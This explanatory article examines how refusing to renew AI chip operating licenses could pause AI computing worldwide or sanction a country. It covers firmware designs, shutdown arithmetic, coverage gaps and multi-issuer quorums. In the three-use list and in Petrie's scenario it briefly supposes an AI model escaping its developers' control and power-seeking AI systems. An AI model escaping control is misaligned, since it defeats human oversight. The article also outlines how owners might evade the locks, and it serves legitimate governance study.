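# Refusing to renew AI chip licenses en masse, as an emergency pause or a sanction

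## What is an AI chip operating license, and what would mass non-renewal be?

An operating license for an AI chip is a signed digital file that lets one particular chip run for a set time or a set amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner supplies another license. Researchers have proposed these licenses as a way for governments to keep some control over powerful chips after they are sold. The issuer, the body that signs the licenses, could remotely stop a large number of chips by declining to renew their licenses. Mass non-renewal means deliberately doing this to a whole class of chips, such as all those in one country or in the world.

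An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic behind modern AI, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and developers of the most capable AI systems connect many thousands of them in data centers. The chips are used for training and inference. Training builds or changes an AI model by processing huge quantities of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. The same chip can usually do both, so a license that only switches a chip on or off cannot stop training while allowing inference to continue.

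### How a license works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest detailed design, which a manufacturer could deliver by updating a chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. Each license is a small file that identifies the chip it is for, carries a serial number, and grants a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work). Petrie's sample license grants 10^15 cycles, which would last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a current AI chip.

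The issuer signs each license with a signing key, a secret number. The chip's firmware holds a matching public key, which lets the chip check that a signature is authentic but does not let anyone produce a new one. From there the procedure is short:

1. When the chip starts up, or when its last allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a license.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, that the serial number is higher than that of any license it has used before, that the allowance makes sense, and that the signature matches the public key.
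3. If the license passes, the chip records the serial number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and goes back to the first step. Without a valid license it reports an error and computes nothing.

None of this needs an internet connection. The owner of an isolated data center could collect the chips' identity numbers, email them to the issuer from another machine and carry the licenses back in. Petrie deliberately kept the design crude, choosing clock cycles because the aim was only to enable or disable chips, whatever they were computing. He thought this was probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put on its chips in 2021, which had to tell one workload from another.

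The scheme needs a chip that rejects altered firmware, prevents a return to older versions, and keeps a record the chip's owner cannot rewrite. Petrie read Nvidia's public documentation as implying that its H100 data-center chip does all three, though he could not tell how much secure memory it had to spare for recording used licenses. He conceded that physical attacks could defeat a firmware implementation of the scheme, but hoped they would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

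Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a later design that moves the license check into the chip's circuitry. Thousands of small "security blocks" would be scattered through each chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as routing data. Each block generates a new random number, the owner sends it to the issuer, and the issuer returns a license that works only for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100.

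An AI chip license can cover every use of the chip or only some. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure in which a second processor monitors the AI chip. That processor could require a license only for particular actions, such as very large training runs, or for any use. Only the second arrangement amounts to a general off-switch, and the report suggests softening it with a "baseline ruleset" of uses allowed without a license. These might include work on small clusters or with specific AI models that the authorities have approved in advance. A chip whose license was not renewed could then still do this restricted work.

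### Why the stop has to be a refusal

A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can easily block a shutdown command by disconnecting the network or filtering the traffic. For that reason, Petrie and colleagues call an expiring license the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. Petrie adds in the 2025 paper that the sender of a shutdown command may not even know where the chips are.

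A chip with an expiring license stops unless it receives a renewal. An owner who cuts the chip's connection only blocks his own renewal, and he has no shutdown message to intercept, because the issuer stops the chip by sending nothing. To keep the chip running, he needs a new signature, which he cannot make without the signing key. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle in a train cab that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

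This seems right, but it shows only that the owner cannot avoid the stop by blocking messages. He might still steal the signing key, tamper with the meter, find a flaw in the firmware, or delay the stop by saving up unused licenses beforehand. Whether non-renewal works therefore depends on how well the chip and the key resist attack, an engineering question that cannot be answered by reasoning about license expiry alone.

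Licenses matter most for remotely stopping chips that the issuer cannot reach, either because someone has smuggled them or because they are in a country that would not let the issuer's officials in. The 2025 paper describes direct physical control of data centers as the most straightforward way to govern computing power, and a government that can send officials to cut the electricity hardly needs a license scheme.

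Because licensed chips stop when their licenses are not renewed, an accident can halt them just as a deliberate refusal would. If the network between owner and issuer fails, the chips stop when their licenses expire. If an attacker destroys every copy of the signing key, they stop and never start again. Petrie recommends keeping backup keys in several places and making licenses last long enough, for example days, for operators to restore a broken connection by other means. But each day added to a license also lets the chips run a day longer after a deliberate refusal.

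### Where the idea came from

The proposal grew out of export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it later asked for technical mechanisms that could support the rules. Two overviews of such mechanisms came out in 2024. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, introduced the term "operating license" in *Secure, Governable Chips*. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND called a similar scheme "offline licensing" in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

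Smuggling was a central worry, and a stolen or smuggled chip is not worth much if it needs a new license every few weeks. Licensing could also benefit manufacturers. The RAND report's subtitle refers to exempting chips from export restrictions, and Petrie likewise suggested in the 2024 paper that companies might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers who are otherwise off limits.

That paper is mostly about engineering, but it also covers mass non-renewal, though not by that name. Petrie writes that if an inspector found chips missing, the regulator could stop licensing those chips. If very dangerous capabilities turned up in a leading AI system, regulators could "delay the allotment of licenses more broadly". He raises the same idea in the introduction, and again when he suggests limiting the number of licenses per chip so that regulators can still halt chips in an emergency.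 He leaves open which organization would make the decisions, though he thinks it should probably not be a chip manufacturer.

The 2025 paper gives a better reason for wanting such a power. Petrie imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of making bioweapons. Anyone with enough chips could repeat the method, knowingly or not, so shutting down only the laboratory that noticed would achieve very little.

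### How mass non-renewal differs from other refusals

An operating license applies after a chip is delivered and must be renewed repeatedly. It differs from an export license, which is a government's legal permission to ship a chip abroad and is needed only once, before delivery. If a government stopped granting export licenses tomorrow, chips delivered last year would keep running as before. A government might make operating-license hardware a condition of export, but refusing one kind of license has no technical effect on the other.

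Refusing a license to one stolen chip uses the same mechanism as mass non-renewal but is a very different decision. The issuer has evidence about that chip, the person who loses the use of it had no right to it, and a mistake means that one owner loses the use of one chip. Mass non-renewal mostly affects owners who have done nothing wrong, for reasons that may be unrelated to how they used their chips.

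The issuer can stop every licensed chip in the world without knowing where any of them are, simply by no longer signing licenses. Stopping only the chips in one country is harder, because the issuer must know which identity numbers belong to chips there. Petrie's 2024 design allows the issuer to ask for a chip's location in the license application, but a smuggler would presumably lie. Unless the issuer had an independent check on location, a country-wide refusal would miss chips that had entered the country under false papers.

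Petrie and colleagues classify operating licenses as "discretionary" enforcement. A rule in a chip's firmware generally binds everyone in the same way, but a licensing body can single out a particular owner or device, even on grounds that no chip could observe for itself, such as a failed inspection. An emergency requires this discretion because nobody can write the rule for it in advance, but the same discretion makes the power easy to abuse.

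Three uses have come up, or follow directly from the design:

- In an international pause, states that had agreed to halt the training of more powerful AI models would stop renewing licenses, so that no party could quietly carry on.
- After a dangerous incident, such as an AI model escaping its developers' control, an issuer would withhold renewals to stop the chips that might be involved before anyone had worked out which ones they were.
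- As a sanction, an issuer would withhold renewals from the chips in one state in order to punish or coerce its government.

The engineering literature is written with the first two kinds of crisis in mind, and it treats something close to the third as a hazard. Petrie and colleagues, for example, want several major states to approve any common rules for the chips, partly so that no single state can use them for its own political ends.

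### What exists now

No AI chip in use today appears to need an operating license, though the evidence is indirect but consistent. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes security blocks for upcoming generations of chips and warns that new hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace existing chips. It describes the firmware version, which, according to the 2024 paper, could reach existing chips within a year, as an earlier proposal. Without licenses in use, nobody could currently order a mass non-renewal.

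Companies can already monitor AI chips, but tracking a chip does not stop it from running. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers watch the performance of their chips across data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which rent out AI computing power, to adopt it. The software can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

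The American bill closest to the subject is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which deals with chips' location. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defense bill, would have the Commerce Department study the options and then, within a year of enactment, require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips that go abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. On-site audits, attestations by a trusted company, and "pings" would all count. Pings are signals whose travel time to and from a known server shows roughly how far away the chip is. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but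 Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America.

The June text keeps a clause on kill switches that supporters of the bill often cite. Under this clause, the section may not be read as directing the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". An operating license would clearly be such a mechanism. The mention of geofencing, which makes a chip work only inside a permitted area, matters because a location check can also act as an operating license. If a chip must hear back from a trusted server to keep running, whoever controls the server can stop the chip by not answering, as Petrie and colleagues point out. The pings that the bill allows for would only report a chip's location.

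The clause is a rule of interpretation that states what the section does not order the Secretary to do. *The Chip Security Act*, an explainer from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, overstates the clause when it says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause does not prohibit Nvidia from choosing to build a license check, and another item in the same list preserves the Secretary's enforcement powers under other laws. The list also exempts chips inside the United States from the whole section.

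The House passed its own version of the defense bill on July 22, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Chip Security Act was still under negotiation in mid-November (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the negotiators needed to attach the Act and two other chip export bills to the defense bill. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated December 8, is a newly introduced bill and not yet law. Neither news report says whether the negotiators kept the kill-switch clause, and its wording may have changed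 since June.

If Congress enacts something close to the June text, the Commerce Department will gain the authority to keep a record of the location and current user of each exported AI chip. That record would contain much of the information a license issuer would need to identify the chips in one country, but it would not let the department stop any chip from operating.

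## How fast and how completely would the chips stop?

When an issuer stops renewing licenses, a licensed chip keeps running until its current license runs out. How fast the chips stop depends on how much running time their owners already hold on the day of the refusal. How complete the stop is depends on coverage, the share of the relevant computing power in chips that need an operating license.

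### The shutdown curve

If every license lasts T days and expiry dates are spread evenly, the same number of chips stops each day after the issuer signs its last license. After t days, the share still running is 1 − t/T, which reaches zero on day T.

When the refusal begins, the average chip has half its license left. If licenses last T days, N chips can therefore still do a total of N·T/2 chip-days of work, where a chip-day is what one chip computes in a day. This residual compute matters more for training than the date the last chip stops, because a training run needs a certain amount of computation, but the timing is often flexible.

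If a cluster had 100,000 chips on 30-day licenses with evenly spread expiry dates, half the chips would stop within 15 days of the end of renewals and the last would stop on day 30. In that time the cluster would do another 1.5 million chip-days of work, a sixth of the 9 million needed for a training run that occupies the whole cluster for 90 days. A run that had just begun could not finish, but one already 75 days in could in principle do so, though more slowly than planned.

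The owner would probably get less useful work than N·T/2. Three quarters of the residual compute falls in the first 15 days, and after that the owner has a shrinking cluster with gaps in it. Training spreads one model across many machines that must stay synchronized, so chips dropping out one by one would force the owner to keep rearranging the work.

The assumption of evenly spread expiries is reasonable for a whole country's chips but less so for one cluster. An operator who installs 100,000 chips in the same week may well renew them all in the same week too. The chips would then stop within days of each other, and the residual compute could be anything from almost nothing to N·T, depending on when in the cycle the refusal came. The average over all possible dates is still N·T/2. An issuer could wait until just before a large renewal to refuse, but not in an emergency.

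### Spare licenses

The chips stop later if owners have stockpiled unused licenses to use after renewals end. With s spare licenses per chip, every chip keeps running for the first s·T days. The number of running chips then declines, reaching zero on day (s + 1)·T. The residual compute becomes N·T·(s + 1/2).

One spare license per chip triples the residual compute in the example, from 1.5 million chip-days to 4.5 million, which is half the compute of the 90-day run. No chip stops before day 30, and the last one stops on day 60. The table repeats the calculation for other license terms, all with 100,000 chips.

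| License term | Spares per chip | Last chip stops | Residual compute (chip-days) | Share of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0 | half a day | 25,000 | 0.3% |
| 7 days | 0 | day 7 | 350,000 | 4% |
| 7 days | 1 | day 14 | 1,050,000 | 12% |
| 7 days | 4 | day 35 | 3,150,000 | 35% |
| 30 days | 0 | day 30 | 1,500,000 | 17% |
| 30 days | 1 | day 60 | 4,500,000 | 50% |

After renewals stop, an owner with weekly licenses and four spares can keep running chips more than twice as long, on average, as an owner with monthly licenses and no spares. So a short license term achieves little unless the issuer also controls how many licenses each owner can hold.

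As a remedy, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes that the issuer require proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before granting more. The chip would provide this proof in a report signed with a key unique to that chip. An owner who saved licenses would then get no new ones.

How well this works depends on what the chip reports. In Petrie's design, a chip records a license as used when it opens the license, before doing any work. If that record is enough to earn the next license, an owner can open one license, immediately request another, and hold nearly two full terms. That is close to the one-spare case, with half a training run still available. A stricter issuer would also require the meter reading and renew only when the current license had almost run out. If renewal opens w days before expiry, the average chip holds T/2 + w days of running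 time. With 30-day licenses and a three-day window, the 100,000 chips would have 1.8 million chip-days left, and the last would stop on day 33.

Proof of use limits stockpiling but does not end it. The window cannot shrink to zero, because owners need some margin for a slow reply, and Petrie would ideally let a chip store several licenses to avoid interrupting its work.

### How short could the term be?

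Petrie's later paper, on security blocks, uses several license durations, each for a different purpose. One calculation gives every block two licenses a day, and another assumes daily licenses over five years. For one kind of block that works without cryptography, he suggests monthly licenses, because each license reveals part of a stored secret. A chip that mixed these blocks would stop when the shortest licenses ran out, since each block controls something the chip needs.

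The firmware scheme for existing chips may not allow terms this short. The safest place to record used licenses is memory that a chip can write to once and never erase. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of this memory. If each license uses one bit and the chip is used for five years, 100 bits allow a new license about every 18 days, and 50 bits about every 36. So although this scheme could be ready soonest, it might also take the longest to stop the chips. Petrie suggests that the chip could instead request fresh authorization rather than rely on its own record, which would avoid the limit but make the system more complicated.

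### Licenses that count work instead of days

The curve so far is for calendar licenses, which expire on a set date. Petrie's sample license is metered, and allows a set number of clock cycles that last just under a week. If every chip runs at full capacity, the two kinds behave alike, and a cluster of 100,000 chips with meters spread evenly between full and empty has about 340,000 chip-days left.

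A metered license has no end date. Unlike a calendar license, it limits how much work the owner can do but not when, so the owner can leave the chips idle and use the remaining allowance next month or next year. This is a serious weakness for an issuer who wants all large training to stop by a given day, because a chip that has used up its allowance may look much the same from outside as one that the owner is saving for later.

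Whether an idle chip keeps its whole allowance depends on what the meter counts. The 2024 design counts clock cycles, so a chip that is switched on but has nothing to do may still use up its allowance. In the 2025 design, the counter goes down only with each authorized operation, so an idle chip loses nothing.

Calendar licenses require the chip to have a reliable date. In an isolated data center, the owner could supply a false one, and a chip can't track time without power. The chip would therefore need a protected clock with its own battery or a signed time message from a trusted server. A license that meters use instead of time avoids this problem.

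### What happens when the power goes off

Both of Petrie's designs also limit saving when a chip loses power. In the 2024 version, the chip keeps its unopened license files but loses whatever remained of the license it had open, because keeping a running total safely through a shutdown would take a kind of memory that existing chips may lack. In the 2025 version, the allowance starts from zero every time the chip is switched on, and a license file saved from before the shutdown should be useless too, because it matches an old random number.

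Owners who have been refused renewal can idle their chips to save the remaining allowance, but they have to keep the chips powered. A blackout, a cooling failure or a routine reboot would erase allowance that the issuer will not replace. Unplugging the chips to move them to another site would also erase it. Under the 2024 design, owners could still take spare license files to the new site, which is another reason for the issuer to limit the number of spares.

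The same feature complicates a legitimate restart. If a refusal turns out to be a mistake, or the crisis passes, every chip that has been off needs a new license before it can compute anything, so the issuer has to be working and able to sign for all of them at once. The amount of data would be manageable. Petrie puts the random numbers a chip must send out at about 10 kilobytes, presumably for each request, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would send roughly one gigabyte. Because all those chips would start new licenses on the same day, the licenses would also expire together, and the next refusal would stop all the chips at about the same time.

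Large clusters often restart machines for repairs and software updates. Owners would lose part of a license each time, so they would reasonably ask for spare licenses to make up for it. An issuer could instead replace the lost allowance on request, which takes more administration but leaves owners with less in reserve.

### Chips that a refusal would not reach

A refusal affects only chips that check for a license, and no chips do so now. If a share c of all chips later does, the share of all chips still running t days after a refusal is 1 − c·t/T until day T, then 1 − c for as long as the refusal lasts.

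The first gap in coverage is chips sold before licensing began. The firmware scheme could be added to them within a year at best, and Petrie roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. He cites two to four years for a stronger hardware version, which only new chips would carry. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think one version of the tamper-proof enclosure could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

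Owners of existing chips would have to install a firmware update, and anyone who ignored it would keep a chip that runs without a license. Petrie would prefer to require the update by law. Failing that, he suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases. Owners would also have to block the chip from going back to its old firmware and prove that they had done so.

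Stopping most of the world's computing power would require persuading only a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. All five are American, so one American law could reach them. They are also the owners least likely to hide from a licensing scheme. The last few percent of computing power would be much harder to stop.

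Hardware licensing would spread quite fast, because new chips quickly outnumber old ones. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued, and every new chip from some date onward needed a license, the licensed share of total computing power would be about 60% after one year, 70% after 16 months, 84% after two years and 95% after a little over three. Such chips would take two to four years to go on sale, so coverage would reach 95% roughly five to seven years after a decision to build them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* likewise notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips never wore out.

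These percentages can mislead, because old chips become a smaller share of the total without disappearing. Epoch AI thinks many chips from 2023 or earlier are still in service.

### Who makes the chips, and where they are

The second gap is makers that stay outside the scheme. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A recent Google chip, the TPUv7, counts as about 2.3 H100e. The conversion uses chips' specifications, so it does not fully capture how they perform in practice.

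Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* breaks down the last quarter of 2025:

| Maker | Shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025 (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

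Licensing would cover around 65% of new chips if only Nvidia adopted it. Adding Google would raise coverage to 87%, and adding AMD and Amazon as well would raise it to 97%. Reaching 95% would therefore require practically every large American maker to take part, even if every older chip had been dealt with. These figures leave out smaller manufacturers, so the true shares would be slightly lower.

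Google is the most important case after Nvidia. Until 2026 it was the only direct customer for its own chips, so it would have been building the license lock into chips mostly for its own data centers. Its supplier Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a scheme that excluded them would miss a great deal of computing power.

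If the refusal is aimed at one country, the location of the chips matters as much as their maker. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Using Epoch AI's data, 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has 18% of the world's chips by number. China has more of the weaker chips, so an issuer who measured coverage by counting chips would overstate China's share of computing power.

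Coverage inside China would probably be well below the world average. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. People who bought chips illegally would not voluntarily install a firmware update that adds the lock. New chips with the lock built in would still need renewals even if they were smuggled.

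Huawei's chips are a small part of the world total, and Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But they are concentrated in China, the country that an American-led refusal would most likely target. At its late-2025 rate, Huawei would produce about 530,000 H100e in a year, roughly a quarter of the 2 million or so that China then had. No foreign issuer could stop those chips unless China agreed to put the lock in them.

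### What 70% and 95% coverage would leave running

Estimates of the world's total stock of AI chips vary, partly because it grows quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it above 15 million H100e in January 2026. Epoch AI's later smuggling study describes 660,000 H100e as roughly 3% of the total at the end of 2025, which implies about 22 million. Twenty million is a reasonable round figure for that date.

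With 70% coverage, a worldwide refusal would leave 6 million H100e running after the last license expired. That is about as much as five leading developers together used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, a total of 6.1 million.

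With 95% coverage, 1 million H100e would be left, about what Meta's laboratory was using. Epoch AI says that a laboratory with that much computing power could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at once. Newer models may need far more than GPT-4 did, but 95% coverage would still allow large-scale training if one organization held the remaining chips.

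The computing power left running would be larger by now. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large sites, with capacity for about 12 million H100e, held roughly 27% of the world's deployed computing power in July 2026. That implies a total of 44 million H100e, which is probably too high because some of those sites were still under construction. Extending the late-2025 sales figures at You's growth rate gives about 33 million for mid-2026 and over 50 million for the end of the year. If the total were 50 million, 70% coverage would leave 15 million running. Coverage of 95% would leave 2.5 million, which is still more than any of the five developers was using a year earlier.

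The risk from the uncovered chips depends on who holds them. If they are spread thinly among universities and small companies, no single owner could train a leading model with them. But they could also all be in one country. Of the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, the uncovered 5% could have been half of China's total, and a worldwide figure of 95% would not have shown this. Even if the chips are scattered, Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together.

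Coverage also affects how much the license term matters. Over H days, where H is at least the license term T, chips that need no license do N·(1 − c)·H chip-days of work, while licensed chips with no spare licenses do N·c·T/2 before they stop. With 30-day licenses, the chips that need no license overtake the licensed ones after 35 days at 70% coverage and after 285 days at 95%. For a stop of a week or two, the issuer should therefore care most about short terms and few spare licenses. For a stop of many months at 70% coverage, shortening the licenses would hardly help, and the issuer would do better to bring more chips into the scheme.

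### Whether the chips would stay stopped

The curve is based on the assumption that a chip stays off once its license expires. A thief with a few stolen chips may be unable to defeat the lock, but a government that holds many thousands of them has money, engineers and time, and might eventually succeed. Petrie designs the security blocks mainly against a secret non-state project with about a billion dollars, and treats a state working openly on chips it holds as the more ambitious case. Scher and Thiergart likewise doubt that the secure processing features of current chips would withstand attacks by well-resourced states.

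If such a state is refused renewal, some of its chips may therefore come back into use after a delay that is hard to predict. A stop of a few weeks could still succeed, but one that had to last for years would need another way to check whether the chips were still off.

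## How many issuers would have to refuse?

The timings above assume that a single issuer can stop the chips by refusing to renew their licenses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI computing, describes a scheme like this, in which a national regulator or a treaty body issues every license. That body can stop or restart the chips without waiting for anyone else, but whoever controls its signing key has power over every licensed chip. If the body belongs to a group of states, they can agree to vote before it acts, but a chip cannot check whether they voted.

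The alternative is to give several issuers a key each and have the chip run only if enough of them sign its license. The more signatures the chip requires, the fewer issuers have to refuse in order to stop it.

### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose there are n issuers and a chip accepts any license with valid signatures from k of them. The chip stops once n − k + 1 issuers have refused, because only k − 1 are left to sign. To start the chip again, k issuers must sign.

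These two numbers always add up to n + 1. If the designers lower the number of refusals needed for a stop by one, they raise the number of signatures needed for a restart by one. For three blocs of states with one key each, the choices are:

| Signatures a license needs | Refusals that stop the chips | Signatures that restart them | Keys a thief needs | Lost keys that stop the chips for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
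| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns repeat the same numbers because a key works the same on a chip whether the issuer or a thief uses it, and losing a key has the same effect as refusing to use it.

The chip also cannot distinguish a refusal from a delay. Suppose each of three issuers independently has a 1% chance of missing any given weekly renewal. If all three must sign, about 3% of renewals will fail, and a chip with no spare licenses will stop by accident about once every eight months. If any two signatures are enough, it will stop about once every 64 years on average. A failure that hit several issuers at once, such as an attack on software they share, would make that interval much shorter.

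Shamir (1979) discussed this trade-off in *How to Share a Secret*, warning that giving every member of a group a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". He advised choosing the group's size (n) and the number of members needed to act (k) so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block action.

Shamir's method splits a key into n pieces, any k of which are enough to rebuild it. For k = 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each bloc gets its own point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, but one point alone leaves every possible key equally likely. For larger k, a curve of degree k − 1 replaces the line. Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1, so for k = 2 there are three pieces, any two of which rebuild the key. If one bloc lost its piece and a spy copied one of the other two,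 the blocs could still sign licenses but the spy could not.

Signing with Shamir's method requires a person or machine to combine the pieces and briefly hold the whole key. A chip could instead count separate signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the report by Petrie and colleagues, includes a short program that does this for firmware updates. It skips signatures from unknown or repeated signers, checks the others against each signer's public key, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. The same check would work for licenses.

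The chip would need to store the list of issuers. In the security blocks that Petrie proposed in 2025, the public keys are part of the circuit, so nobody could add or remove an issuer during the chip's lifetime. *Technical Options* would let an approved update change both the list and k.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts multiparty control in the lowest of four feasibility grades because no prototype exists. Open questions include how to choose the issuers and what a chip should do when one of them does not respond. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, deliberately leaves out the institutions that would run them.

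### Any one signature is enough

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the same report, suggest this arrangement as a protection against abuse. If a license from any one of several major states is enough, those states can disable somebody's chips only if they all agree to. A state with its own key can license its own chips whatever the others want, and a state without one needs only one friendly issuer.

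A stop then lasts only as long as the agreement does. An issuer that changed its mind could restart its own chips, or anyone else's, without telling the others. They would find this hard to check because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, an issuer can prove that it granted a license by showing it, but proving that it didn't is much harder. According to *Technical Options*, the proof would probably need evidence from every device that holds the signing key. The issuer would also have to convince the others that it had no other copies of the key.

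This quorum suits states that fear abuse more than a failed stop. It would work poorly in an emergency if one major state disagreed about the danger.

### Every issuer must sign

If every issuer must sign, each has a veto over every licensed chip. Aarne and Petrie consider this as a way to keep one state from getting too far ahead in AI. Each bloc of states could disable much of the others' computing power by refusing to sign. They do not expect blocs to use the veto regularly. It is meant to give states that are behind some leverage to persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a milder version of mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They also describe a narrower veto that would cover only new kinds of training run or much larger deployments of existing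 models, but think it would be harder to build.

Each license names one chip, so a bloc could sign for its own chips and refuse to sign for a rival's. But its own chips would also need the rival's signature, and the rival would presumably retaliate by withholding it. The United States has roughly seven times China's AI computing power, so it would lose far more in a mutual shutdown. A lagging state might therefore want this arrangement, while the leading state might not.

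Others have proposed similar vetoes over individual training runs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) compares multiparty control to handing out vetoes, and says it would discourage smuggling because a diverted chip would be useless without approval. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) compare multiparty control to permissive action links, the locks that require several authorized people to unlock a nuclear weapon. They say it would make it harder for one party to act recklessly, but warn that it could "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto.

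The nuclear comparison helps less with licenses for general use. A nuclear weapon is locked for almost all its life, so withholding the code disrupts nothing from day to day. But AI chips run continuously, and one missing signature would shut down businesses and public services that had nothing to do with the dispute.

In defense of the veto, Aarne and Petrie write that one could see the consent of all major parties as a justified requirement, since AI development could affect the survival of humanity. They think the veto would be more practical if it covered chips for research and development, while chips that run finished models kept a basic set of permissions.

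### Two of three

A majority rule among three blocs prevents any one of them from stopping the chips alone or keeping them running against the wishes of the other two. However, it also lets two blocs sign for each other's chips and refuse to sign for the third's. The third bloc cannot keep its own chips running, and it cannot retaliate because the other two don't need its signature.

Aarne and Petrie raise the same concern about majority votes on the rules that chips enforce. A controlling group could write a rule to slow a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country, perhaps because of a political quarrel or to force a leading developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes to block new rules.

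Votes do not have to be equal. In one of Shamir's examples, a company president holds three pieces of the key, each vice-president two and each executive one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could have different numbers of votes, and that even a large multinational company might bargain for a vote. If approval takes k of n votes, a state with n − k + 1 votes can block it alone. For example, if approval takes seven of ten votes, a state with four can block it. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few because the remaining k votes would still be enough for approval.

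A veto protects a state less well under licensing than under rule-making. A state with four of those ten votes could block any new restriction on its chips. Under licensing, it could use the same four votes to stop other states' chips, but it would need seven, alone or with allies, to keep its own running. Requiring everyone's consent also makes a new restriction harder to pass but a license easier to block. Aarne and Petrie note that the most risk-tolerant state decides the outcome when all must approve a new rule. If all must approve a license, the outcome depends instead on the most cautious state, or the one most willing to bargain.

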